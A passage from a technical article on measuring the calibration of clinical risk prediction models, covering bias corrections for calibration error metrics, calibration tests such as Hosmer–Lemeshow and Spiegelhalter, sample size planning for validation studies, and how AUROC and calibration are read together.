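| 2,000 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 15.9 |

Neither model changes from row to row, so the decline in each column comes from the estimation. For the first model, the average ICI with 500 patients is three times the average with 32,000 and hardly above 12.0, the noise floor for 500 patients.

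The bias also makes the two models look more similar than they are. The second model's ICI is 1.5 times the first's with 500 validation patients and 3.6 times the first's with 32,000.

### Plug-in and inversion corrections

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two kinds of correction. Both need only the estimated curve and its standard error at each person's predicted risk, which standard smoothing software provides.

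The *plug-in* method treats the observed gap as the true gap, calculates the folding bias for a gap of that size, and subtracts it. If the curve lies 0.03 from the diagonal with a standard error of 0.03, the bias for a true gap of one standard error is 0.17 × 0.03 ≈ 0.005, so the corrected gap is 0.025.

The plug-in method usually corrects too little when the true gap is small, because folding makes the observed gap too large on average, and the calculated bias is smaller for larger gaps. The *inversion* method finds the true gap that would produce the observed gap on average. In the example, a true gap of 0.022 gives an average estimated gap of 0.03, so the corrected value is 0.022. An observed gap of 0.02 would be below 0.80 standard errors, the lowest average that any true gap can give. The inversion method then sets the gap to 0, while the plug-in method gives 0.011.

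The plug-in and inversion methods each have a local and a global version. The local plug-in corrects each person's gap separately and replaces negative results with 0. The global plug-in allows negative values for individuals and replaces only a negative total with 0. Local inversion solves for each gap separately, while global inversion shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps would produce the observed ICI on average.

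A worked example of global inversion uses a data set of 248 people that comes with R. The raw ICI is 0.055 and the noise floor is 0.043. The common factor is 0.68, which reduces the ICI to 0.038.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also compared the corrections in the simulations that compared loess with two other smoothers. Each cell gives the result for a loess curve first, then for a generalised additive model.

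| Correction | ICI bias removed, true model | ICI bias removed, miscalibrated models | Change in average absolute error, miscalibrated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local plug-in | 27%, 24% | 50%, 48% | −12%, −2% |
| Local inversion | 39%, 36% | 65%, 46% | −13%, 0% |
| Global plug-in | 43%, 34% | 70%, 44% | −12%, +1% |
| Global inversion | 66%, 52% | 72%, 42% | −2%, +10% |

Global inversion removed the most bias when the model was the true one, which is where the bias does the most damage. For miscalibrated models, it sometimes shrank the ICI too much. With the additive model, it reduced the bias but gave estimates that were on average 10% further from the truth than the raw ones. The other three corrections did little harm in any setting, but removed less of the bias when the model was the true one.

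In the GUSTO samples of 500, the best correction depended on the model. For the well-calibrated model, the local plug-in lowered the ICI from 13.0 to 10.0 per thousand, global plug-in and local inversion lowered it to 8.6, and global inversion lowered it to 6.7. The corrected values in samples of 32,000 were around 4, so even the best method left some bias. For the poorly calibrated model, global inversion overcorrected, lowering the ICI from 19.4 to 14.4 when the value in large samples was about 16. Local inversion and global plug-in came closer, at 15.8 and 16.0.

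An analyst does not know in advance which kind of model they have, but can compare the raw ICI with the noise floor. The correction matters a great deal when the two are close, but makes little difference when the ICI is several times the noise floor. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion as the default and leave it to future research to set a precise rule for when to correct.

The corrected gaps can also provide the E50 and E90. For the E90 of the true model, the local methods removed only 7% to 16% of the bias, compared with 53% to 68% for global inversion. The E90 depends on the largest estimated gaps, which are often several standard errors from zero even when the model is calibrated, because they occur where chance has moved the curve furthest. Local corrections barely reduce these gaps, while global inversion shrinks them along with the rest.

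Analysts usually bootstrap a confidence interval for the ICI, but the ICI in each resample also has folding bias, which pushes the interval upwards. The interval can't include 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because an average of absolute gaps is always positive in practice. Applying a global correction within each resample allows some results to be exactly 0. Nobody has yet tested how often such intervals contain the true ICI.

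### Comparing subgroups of different sizes

Comparing raw ICIs is a poor way to check whether a model is as well calibrated for a minority group as for the majority, because the noise floor is higher in smaller groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a study in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. With a tenfold difference in size and similar risks, the noise floor is about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as high in the smaller group, so a perfectly calibrated model would seem to have about three times the calibration error there.

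The bias can make a model look unfair when it isn't, and it can also hide real unfairness. A model may be less accurate for a small group because its development data included few people from that group. A higher raw ICI for that group could reflect either this problem or noise, so a reader who knows about the bias may wrongly dismiss a real problem.

Even equally large groups can have different noise floors, because the standard error of an observed proportion is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), which is 1.8 times as large at a true risk q of 20% as at 5%. The comparison is fairer if the analyst corrects both ICIs and shows both calibration curves with their confidence bands.

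### Binned errors can be too low or too high

Machine learning researchers usually calculate the ECE with 15 equal-width bins covering predicted risks from 0 to 1. Folding inflates the ECE as it does the ICI, but binning can lower it, because errors within a bin can cancel out. In the invented data, for example, putting the people with predicted risks of 0.3 and 0.6 into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.05 to 0.01.

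Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For any set of bins, they construct outcomes that give a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In this construction, the model's predictions in each bin are too low for half of the people and too high for the rest, so these errors cancel.

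This also happened with a real, recalibrated image classifier. Its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Finer bins contain fewer observations, however, so the estimate is noisier.

For squared gaps, Kumar and colleagues showed how fast it grows. Each bin adds a bias of around 1/n, where n is the size of the sample, so B bins add around B/n. An older correction from meteorology subtracts an estimate of it:

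corrected squared error = sum of (share of people in bin) × [(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(number in bin − 1)],

where p is the bin's predicted risk and o its observed proportion. In the invented data, this lowers the squared error from 0.0050 to 0.0044. For a given accuracy, the uncorrected estimate needs a sample that grows in proportion to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs a sample that grows only with its square root.

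Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of binned calibration errors on simulated data with known calibration, drawn from smooth curves fitted to the results of ten image classifiers. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of images gave less bias than bins of equal width. These classifiers give most images a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all the images in the top bin and leave too few in the others to estimate the proportion correct reliably.

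Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins. It adds one bin at a time for as long as the observed proportions rise from each bin to the next. Averaged over their simulations, its bias was about a third smaller than that of the corrected estimate with 15 bins, but the corrected estimate had less bias for perfectly calibrated models. The simulations suited the new method because all the simulated calibration curves rose steadily, as it assumes.

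A biased measure of miscalibration can lead to a worse model. Roelofs and colleagues used calibration errors to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while the new measure did so for seven.

### Checking only the direction of each error

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the folding bias by never taking the absolute value of an estimated gap. Their method divides the validation sample into five parts and works as follows:

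1. Fit a recalibration model to four of the parts.
2. For each person in the fifth part, check whether the recalibrated risk is above or below the original prediction p.
3. If it is above, record y − p, where y is the person's outcome (0 or 1). If it is below, record p − y.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the recorded values.

At a given predicted risk, the expected recorded value is the true absolute gap if the recalibration model gets the gap's direction right, and minus that gap if it gets the direction wrong. The average therefore can't exceed the true calibration error in expectation, although noise can push it higher in a single sample.

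A crude recalibration model can be good enough because only the direction of its corrections matters. Logistic recalibration corrected less than a third of the invented model's miscalibration, but it moved both wrong predictions in the right direction. If this fit had come from another sample, the method would recover the full 0.05, with 0 from the first group, 0.3 × 0.1 from the second and 0.2 × 0.1 from the third.

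Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 models for yes-or-no outcomes. The true calibration error is unknown in real data, so they replaced the real outcomes with ones simulated from probabilities they had learned from the real outcomes. Half of the models had a true ECE below 0.012. Most estimators that used the same people to fit a curve and measure its distance from the diagonal overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the data sets. The cross-validated estimators did so in 13% to 34%.

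The default version of the new method, which uses machine learning for the recalibration, typically recovered 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the true squared error. For the squared error, the recalibration model has to get the size of each gap right as well as its direction. An ECE with 15 equally large bins was about as accurate as the default version, and estimators that reuse the data ranked models by ECE more reliably.

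Berta and colleagues prove that no method can remove the bias completely, even in the simplest setting, where n people share the same predicted risk p and true risk q. The expected value of any estimator is then a polynomial in q, so it cannot equal the true gap |q − p| for every q, because the gap has a kink at q = p and polynomials are smooth.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that the cross-validated method does not provide an E50 or E90, does not extend to incomplete follow-up, and may give results that depend on how many parts the data are split into. They also expect a biased smoother to affect it less, because it uses only the direction of miscalibration from the smoother. Neither study compared cross-validation with global inversion on the same data.

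### Why honest predictions can look worse than a constant

A constant prediction can have a lower expected ECE than the true risks because of the noise floor. With more groups, each group has fewer people and a larger standard error, so for n people in m groups, the expected ECE of the true risks is proportional to √(m/n). A constant prediction that is right on average puts everyone in one group, so its expected ECE is proportional to 1/√n.

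Suppose the true risks of 1,000 people are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that predicts each risk exactly has an average ECE of about 0.031 with ten groups and about 0.1 with 100 groups, while an uninformative model that predicts 0.5 for everyone averages about 0.013. With 100,000 people, the exact model's ten-group average falls to 0.0031 and the uninformative model's to 0.0013, so the uninformative model still has the lower ECE by the same factor.

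Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all predictions with their average never increases the ECE. Their proof also covers smoother measures, so these share the problem. They call a calibration measure *truthful* if it is proper for a whole sample of independent outcomes.

Their truthful measures are the modified errors described earlier, which square each group's total difference between predictions and outcomes, add the squares, and divide by n². The usual squared error divides each squared total by the size of its group, so its noise depends on the grouping. A model can therefore reduce its expected error by moving people into fewer groups.

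One such measure uses only two groups, those below and those above a cut-off, and averages the result over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. In the invented data, predictions minus outcomes add up to 0, −30 and +20 in the three risk groups. A cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6 gives sums of −30 below it and +20 above it, and their squares add up to 900 + 400 = 1,300. With any other cut-off, the squares add up to 10² = 100. The average over all cut-offs is 0.3 × 1,300 + 0.7 × 100 = 460, so the measure is 460 / 1,000² = 0.00046. If the three predicted risks were correct, the measure's expected value would be 0.00016.

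These measures have drawbacks. The value 0.00046 is not an average gap in risk, so it is hard to explain to a doctor, and the measure's expected value for a calibrated model depends on the sample size. The groups still have to be chosen sensibly, because with a single group the measure is truthful but checks only calibration-in-the-large.

The advantage for true risks is also tiny. Suppose the true risks in the invented data are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. In new samples of 1,000 people, the two-group measure has an expected value of 0.000167 for the true risks and 0.000197 for a constant prediction of 0.27. In a single sample, chance moves the value for the constant prediction by about 0.00028 in either direction, which is nine times the difference between the two expected values.

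Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, study a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that uses equally large groups. They prove that if two models are calibrated and one has an expected score at least as good as the other's on every proper scoring rule, its ECE under this version is no higher, however many groups the analyst chooses. The usual ECE does not guarantee this. For outcomes with more than two categories, averaging the error over all categories keeps the measure truthful, but checking only the category with the highest predicted probability generally does not.

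Truthfulness depends on independent outcomes, so it is not guaranteed when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction and earlier outcomes may affect later ones. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct approximately truthful measures for this setting, whose shortfall from exact truthfulness shrinks rapidly as the number of predictions grows.

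### Tiny changes in prediction can make the ECE jump

In the population described earlier, half the people carry a marker and have a true risk of 0.5, while the others have a true risk of 0.1. If ECE is computed by grouping people who have the same prediction, a model that predicts 0.3 for everyone has an ECE of 0. Changing the prediction to 0.301 for carriers and 0.299 for the others moves every prediction closer to the true risk and slightly improves the Brier score. But there are now two groups, each with a gap of 0.199 between predicted and true risk, so the ECE jumps to 0.199.

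Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, worked out when this happens. If people fall into a finite number of types, the ECE can jump only for a model that gives the same prediction to types with different true risks. The change separates the types, and errors that had cancelled out become visible. With continuous predictors, the ECE can jump even if no sizeable group shares a prediction. In their example, a calibrated model with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an ECE of 0, and an arbitrarily small change raises it to about one third. (The article gives one half, but its integral comes to one third.)

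A flexible calibration curve can also jump. With only two distinct predictions, even Cox's recalibration equation passes through both observed proportions, and the calibration slope in the marker example is about 230.

Measures of how far the predictions are from a calibrated set avoid the problem. The *distance to calibration* is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them calibrated. In the marker example it is at most 0.001, since moving everyone back to 0.3 is enough. The *smooth calibration error* multiplies each person's difference between prediction and outcome by a weight that can change only gradually with the predicted risk, and takes the largest average that any such weights can produce. People with predictions of 0.299 and 0.301 must have almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel and the result is about 0.0002.

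Hartline and colleagues' two-group measure is also continuous, because few cut-offs fall between 0.299 and 0.301. A version that uses absolute totals instead of squared ones is always within a factor of three of the distance to calibration, but it is not truthful.

Another approach keeps the ECE but smooths the predictions. The smooth ECE that Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2024 replaces bins with kernel smoothing and chooses the bandwidth automatically. Chidambaram and colleagues add random noise to the logits before calculating the error, which pools people with nearly equal predictions.

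This noisy version and the ordinary binned ECE were nearly identical for image classifiers on three standard data sets, which suggests that these networks were not close to a jump. Binning also hides the jump in the marker example unless a bin boundary falls between 0.299 and 0.301. The problem is more likely to matter for simple medical scores that give large groups of patients exactly the same risk, because a small revision can split a group whose members have very different true risks.

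## How much data does calibration assessment need, and what can a test show?

Summaries of miscalibration have no clear cutoff for calling a model miscalibrated, and most are above zero by chance even for a perfectly calibrated model. Researchers have therefore long used significance tests, which give the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the model were perfectly calibrated. The likelihood-ratio test of the calibration intercept and slope misses some errors that other tests can detect.

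### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published the best-known calibration test in 1980. The analyst sorts people by predicted risk and divides them into groups, usually ten of equal size. In each group, the analyst compares the observed number of events, O, with the expected number, E, which is the sum of the predicted risks:

HL = sum over groups of (O − E)² / (n × p̄ × (1 − p̄)),

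where n is the number of people in the group and p̄ is their average predicted risk. The denominator is roughly the variance of O if the predictions are right, so chance adds about 1 per group.

If the model is calibrated, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of groups in a validation sample, but are two fewer in the development data of a logistic model, because fitting the model has already brought observed and expected events closer together. With ten groups, the 5% cut-off is 18.3 for validation data and 15.5 for development data.

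In the invented data, the three predicted risks form natural groups, and

HL = 0 + 30²/63 + 20²/48 = 22.6.

With three degrees of freedom, the cut-off is 7.8 and the p-value is about 0.00005. But if the people with predicted risks of 0.3 and 0.6 share a group, that group has 220 observed and 210 expected events, the statistic drops to 0.8, and the p-value rises to 0.66. Continuous predictions have no natural groups, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of grouping.

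The result also depends heavily on the sample size. The table shows the test's results for two models that predict the same three risks as the invented model. One model has the same errors as in the invented data, and the other predicts a risk 0.01 too low for everyone. The observed proportions equal the true risks in every row.

| People | Errors of 0.1 for half the people | Every risk 0.01 too low |
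|---|---|---|
| 100 | HL = 2.3, p = 0.52 | HL = 0.1, p = 0.99 |
| 1,000 | HL = 22.6, p < 0.001 | HL = 0.8, p = 0.85 |
| 10,000 | HL = 226, p < 0.001 | HL = 7.8, p = 0.05 |
| 100,000 | HL = 2,262, p < 0.001 | HL = 78, p < 0.001 |

With 100 people, the test misses errors that could change treatment. In real samples of that size, where chance also affects the observed proportions, it would detect these errors only about one time in five. With 100,000 people, it strongly rejects a model whose errors hardly matter to any patient.

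Squaring the differences also removes their direction. If 60 of the people with a predicted risk of 0.3 had the event instead of 120, the statistic would be the same, although the predictions would be too high instead of too low. In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023) list both the arbitrary groups and the missing direction among the criticisms of the test.

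Calibration tests differ from most other goodness-of-fit tests for logistic regression, which check whether the model needs more predictors or a different formula. A model that predicts the prevalence for everyone is moderately calibrated, but it would fail such a test if any useful predictor were available. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 thesis, compared about 30 tests of both kinds in simulations. Five had both high power and a correct false-alarm rate, including the test behind the calibration belt but not the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The thesis still recommends calibration plots, because they revealed faults that formal tests often missed.

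### Spiegelhalter's z test

David Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, needs no groups. If every predicted risk is right, a person with predicted risk p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so we can calculate what the model's Brier score should be. The test compares this figure with the actual score:

z = [sum of (y − p)² − sum of p(1 − p)] / √(sum of (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the numerator under perfect calibration, so z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In the invented data, the squared errors sum to 172, and their expected sum is 156. The variance is 28.8 + 10.1 + 1.9 = 40.8, so z = 16/6.39 ≈ 2.5, with a p-value of 0.012.

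Because y is 0 or 1, the numerator of the test statistic equals the sum of (1 − 2p)(y − p). The error y − p therefore has a positive weight when p is below 0.5, a negative weight when p is above 0.5, and no weight when p is 0.5. Predictions that are too extreme give a positive z, because more events than predicted occur at low predicted risks and fewer at high ones. Predictions that are too moderate give a negative z.

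Other patterns of miscalibration can cancel out. The earlier example of 1,200 people had 30 more events than predicted at a predicted risk of 0.2, 60 fewer at 0.5 and 30 more at 0.8. The test weights these differences by 0.6, 0 and −0.6, so z is 0 even though every prediction is wrong by 0.1. A model whose logits are all too low can also pass if its predicted risks are spread evenly around 0.5. Because the test assesses only calibration, a model with no discrimination can pass.

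### Cumulative differences

Mark Tygert proposed a plot in 2020 that avoids both groups and smoothing. The analyst

1. orders people from the lowest to the highest predicted risk;
2. calculates y − p, the outcome minus the predicted risk, for each person;
3. plots the running total of these differences, divided by the sample size, against the share of people included so far.

In the invented data, the path is at 0 after the first group of 500 people, rises to 0.03 over the next 300, and falls to 0.01 over the last 200. The slope over each group is that group's average error. The second group is 30% of the people, so its slope is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1, and the third is 20%, so its slope is −0.02/0.2 = −0.1. The path rises where predictions are too low and falls where they are too high. Its final height is the event proportion minus the average prediction.

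Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, summarise the plot by the path's greatest distance from zero, which Sadatsafavi and Petkau call C*, or by its range from lowest to highest point. Both are 0.03 here. As the sample grows, both approach zero for a calibrated model, but a binned error does not if the bins become so narrow that each holds only a few people. They also argue that a measure with no settings to choose suits regulators, since nobody can adjust the bins to get a better result.

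In a finite sample, noise still keeps C* above zero when the model is calibrated. Its average is then about 1.25 standard deviations of the path's final height, or 0.016 with the invented model's predictions. C* can also miss errors that change direction often. If 1,000 people were split by predicted risk into ten groups of 100, with predictions alternately 0.1 too low and 0.1 too high from group to group, the path would stay within about 0.01 of zero, apart from noise. Real calibration functions rarely alternate like this.

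### From a path to a test

If the predictions are right, each person's expected contribution to the path is zero and the path is a random walk. Dividing the running total of y − p by √(sum of p(1 − p)) gives the final height a standard deviation of 1. Sadatsafavi and Petkau also make each person's horizontal step equal to their share of the total variance. In large samples, a calibrated model's path then behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk, whose properties are well known.

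The Brownian motion test of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues uses the greatest distance from zero. In the invented data, that distance, measured at the ends of the groups, is 30/√156 = 2.40, and the p-value is 0.033.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau's *bridge test* splits the evidence into two parts. The first is the path's final height, 10/√156 = 0.80, which tests calibration-in-the-large and gives a p-value of 0.42. The second is the path's greatest distance from a straight line joining its start and end, which is 1.85, with a p-value of 0.002. In large samples, the two results are independent if the model is calibrated, so Fisher's method can combine them into one p-value, here 0.007.

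| Test | Invented data (1,000 people) | Example with slope 1 and intercept 0 (1,200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio, intercept and slope | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Spiegelhalter | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| Brownian motion | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Bridge | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, one group per predicted risk | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test has the smallest p-values because its groups match the model's three predicted risks exactly, which is impossible with continuous predictions. The two path tests assume continuous predictions, so their p-values here are approximate.

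Sadatsafavi and Petkau simulated calibrated models 10,000 times per scenario. With a nominal error rate of 5%, both path tests rejected slightly too few models in small samples, and their rejection rates came close to 5% only with at least 250 people. As a rough guide, Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest that the sum of p(1 − p) over everyone in the sample should be at least 30, where p is a person's predicted risk.

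They then simulated miscalibrated models with samples of 100, 250 and 1,000. When the errors followed Cox's recalibration equation, the likelihood-ratio test had the highest power, as theory predicts. The bridge test almost always had the next highest, ahead of the Hosmer–Lemeshow and Brownian motion tests. When the errors followed a curve, the likelihood-ratio test sometimes had little power. The bridge test had less power than the Brownian motion test mainly when only the average prediction was wrong, because half of its evidence then contains no signal.

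In the GUSTO-I heart attack data, the path shows where a model's predictions are too high or too low, which a p-value does not. Sadatsafavi and Petkau tested two models on 23,034 American patients. The model fitted to all 17,796 patients from other countries had a bridge p-value of 0.27. The one fitted to only 500 of them had a p-value below 0.001, although its average prediction was almost exactly right and its AUROC was 0.810, against 0.814 for the first model. Its path rose until a predicted risk of 0.23 and then fell, because predictions below that point were too low by an average of 0.004 and those above it were too high by an average of 0.086.

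*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) starts from the same cumulative sums to check predicted treatment benefits. These are harder to assess because nobody can observe one patient both with and without the treatment.

### Rules of 100 or 200 events

A small sample leaves the size of calibration errors uncertain, however good the test. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) resampled a large data set to see how six published models performed in validation samples of different sizes. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Other studies reached similar figures, including a minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a flexible calibration curve.

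Rules of thumb for the number of events ignore the spread of the predicted risks. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated validation studies with different prevalences, numbers of events and spreads of the linear predictor. Estimates of calibration were often imprecise even with 200 events, and the number of events needed varied with the model.

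### A calculation at 10% prevalence

In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (2021), Riley, Debray and colleagues calculate sample size from the confidence interval width that researchers want for each performance measure. Each measure has its own formula, and the required sample size is the largest result.

For the O:E ratio, Riley and colleagues use the cruder of the two earlier standard error formulas, √((1 − prevalence)/(number of events)). An interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires a standard error of 0.051, so

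N = 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.051²) ≈ 3,461.

The calibration slope has a standard error of 1/√(N × A), where A is the average of r(1 − r)(L − m)², the quantity introduced with Cox's equation. If the linear predictor has a normal distribution with the same variance in people with and without the event, an AUROC of 0.7 implies a variance of 0.55 in each group, and A comes to about 0.044. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore needs

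N = 1 / (0.051² × 0.044) ≈ 8,700.

For the AUROC, an interval from 0.65 to 0.75 needs 1,154 people.

| Measure | Interval with 1,000 people (100 events) | Target interval | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 1,154 |
| O:E ratio | 0.83 to 1.20 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 3,461 |
| Calibration slope | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.90 to 1.10 | about 8,700 |

The calibration slope requires the most data, about 870 events. A sample that meets the rule of 100 events measures discrimination fairly well but can barely distinguish a well-calibrated model from a badly overfitted one. Widening the target range for the slope to 0.85–1.15 lowers the requirement to about 3,900 people. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 spreads its predictions more widely and would need about 4,200 people to meet the original target.

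The targets are a matter of judgement. At a prevalence of 10%, an O:E ratio of 1.1 means an event proportion of 11% instead of 10%. Riley and colleagues suggest that a wider interval may be enough in this case, and an interval from 0.71 to 1.41 needs only 294 people.

The assumed spread of predictions matters just as much. In an example of mechanical heart valve failure, with a prevalence of 1.8%, estimating the calibration slope required 9,835 people. Assuming instead a normal distribution that appeared to match a published histogram reduced this to 4,555, but that distribution was too wide and implied a prevalence of 5%.

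A precise estimate of the calibration slope does not guarantee a precise calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, therefore advise simulating many validation samples of the planned size and drawing all their calibration curves on one plot. They did this for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated, and simulated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated.

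| People | Events | Basis for the sample size | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | Rule of thumb | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | Rule of thumb | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | Slope interval 0.3 wide | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | Slope interval 0.2 wide | 0.05 to 0.10 |

They considered 949 people sufficient, because more than doubling the sample narrowed the spread only slightly. Precision matters most around the risks at which doctors would change treatment.

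### Choosing a sample size by the value of information

These formulas treat the model's expected performance as known, although the study is meant to measure it. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed values with probability distributions based on earlier studies. They draw a possible prevalence, AUROC and calibration function from these, simulate a validation sample, and repeat this many times. Researchers can then choose a sample size that has, for example, a 90% chance of giving an interval no wider than the target. With the older formulas, they can only aim for the target width on average.

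The same simulations can show how much a study would improve decisions. The calculation uses net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives. Suppose existing evidence gives an 80% chance that using a model yields 4 more net true positives per 1,000 patients than treating everyone, and a 20% chance that it yields 6 fewer.

- Without a new study, the best choice is to use the model, with an expected gain of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0.
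- With perfect information, doctors would use the model only if it is better, for a gain of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.
- With a study that identifies the better option 90% of the time, the gain is 0.8 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 6 = 2.76.

The study is therefore worth 0.76 net true positives per 1,000 patients, or 63% of the 1.2 that perfect information would add. A larger study would add more, but with diminishing returns. To choose a sample size, researchers can multiply the gain at each size by the number of patients affected, subtract the cost of recruitment expressed in net true positives, and pick the size with the highest result.

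For the covid-19 model, the older method required 1,056 people to estimate the calibration slope precisely, using slightly different inputs from the calculation above. The value-of-information approach suggested considerably fewer, because it can be clear which option is better even when the slope is still uncertain. But that smaller sample size applies only to the decision threshold used in the calculation, and a hospital that wants to tell patients their risks still needs a precise estimate of calibration.

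### Uncertainty from the development sample

A larger validation sample cannot remove uncertainty that comes from developing the model on few patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate this uncertainty from the uncertainty due to a limited validation sample. They use the fitted model's estimated uncertainty to draw thousands of plausible sets of weights, apply each set to the validation sample, and measure how much performance varies.

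In one example, a model was developed on 1,231 GUSTO-I patients from one region, 99 of whom died, and validated on 1,717 patients from another. The calibration slope was 1.13, with a conventional interval of 0.91 to 1.34. Including the uncertainty in the model's weights, which accounted for 78% of the total variance, widened the interval to 0.67 to 1.58. For the Brier score, this uncertainty accounted for only 12% of the variance. The O:E ratio was 0.76, and its interval widened from 0.63–0.92 to 0.56–1.02, so it no longer excluded 1.

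A hospital that will use this exact equation needs the conventional interval, because the equation will not change. The wider interval shows how much the result might differ if the developers repeated their work on another sample, which matters to a guideline committee that expects updated versions. If most of the uncertainty comes from development, more development data will help more than another validation study.

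### Tests or intervals

A test is most useful when perfect calibration is plausible. Sadatsafavi and Petkau give two examples, validating a model in a sample from the same population as the development data and checking a model after recalibration. A test on the same data used for recalibration is only approximately valid, and only if the update was small, such as a change to the intercept. A test of the whole path or curve can also show whether an apparent bend is more than chance, which is hard to judge from a pointwise band.

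In most external validations, the hospital, the patients or the period differ from those in the development data, so nobody expects exact calibration. With a large enough sample, a calibration test will then reject every model, and what matters is how large the errors are and at which risks they occur.

An interval shows how large the error could be in both situations where the Hosmer–Lemeshow test misleads. With 100 people and the invented model's errors, the test gives a p-value of 0.52. The group with a predicted risk of 0.3 has 12 events among 30 people, so the 95% interval for its event proportion is 0.25 to 0.58. The data are compatible with a correct prediction and with a risk almost twice as high. With 100,000 people and predictions that are 0.01 too low, the test strongly rejects the model. The interval at a predicted risk of 0.1 is 0.107 to 0.113, so the error is real but small.

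Intervals can also support a claim that a model is well calibrated on average. If the whole interval for the O:E ratio lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the data are incompatible with a larger average error. A non-significant test can't support this claim, because small samples often give non-significant results even when calibration is poor. A validation study should therefore report the O:E ratio, the slope and the calibration curve with their intervals, and use a p-value only as a supplement.

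## How should AUROC and calibration be read together?

Even a precise calibration curve shows only whether predicted risks match observed proportions. Doctors also need a model to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to patients who do not, and the AUROC measures how well it does this.

Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100. The 894 women would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would remain 0.911. But no woman would have a predicted risk above 1%, so a doctor who recommends advanced surgery from a risk of 10% would recommend it to nobody, including the 434 women with cancer. If every woman were instead given the prevalence, 49%, as her predicted risk, the model would be calibrated. But every pair of women would be tied, so the AUROC would be 0.5, and the same doctor would recommend advanced surgery to everybody.

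### ADNEX before and after recalibration

Logistic recalibration does not change the order of the patients, so it changes calibration and leaves the AUROC alone.

| Measure | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ICI | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |

The original model ranks women well, with a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.894 to 0.927, but its predicted risks are too low. In total, 81 more women had cancer than it predicted, and the predicted risks were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Readers need the calibration results to see these errors, and the AUROC to see that the model ranks women well enough to be worth correcting.

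The recalibrated model looks better than it should in the right-hand column, because Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women. That method guarantees an O:E ratio of 1 and a slope of 1, so these values do not predict performance at another hospital. The bootstrap interval for the recalibrated ECE, 0.019 to 0.050, lies entirely above the estimate of 0.017 because of the folding bias in each resample.

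### Estimating the AUROC from a sample

The AUROC of a sample is the share of correctly ordered pairs, and its standard error depends on how much that share differs from person to person. In the invented data, a person with the event and a predicted risk of 0.1 ranks above 31% of the people without the event, counting ties as half. The shares are 74% at 0.3 and 93% at 0.6. Across the 270 people with the event, these shares have a variance of 0.048. The matching shares for the 730 people without the event have a variance of 0.065. DeLong's method, the usual one, combines them:

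SE(AUROC) = √(0.048/270 + 0.065/730) ≈ 0.016.

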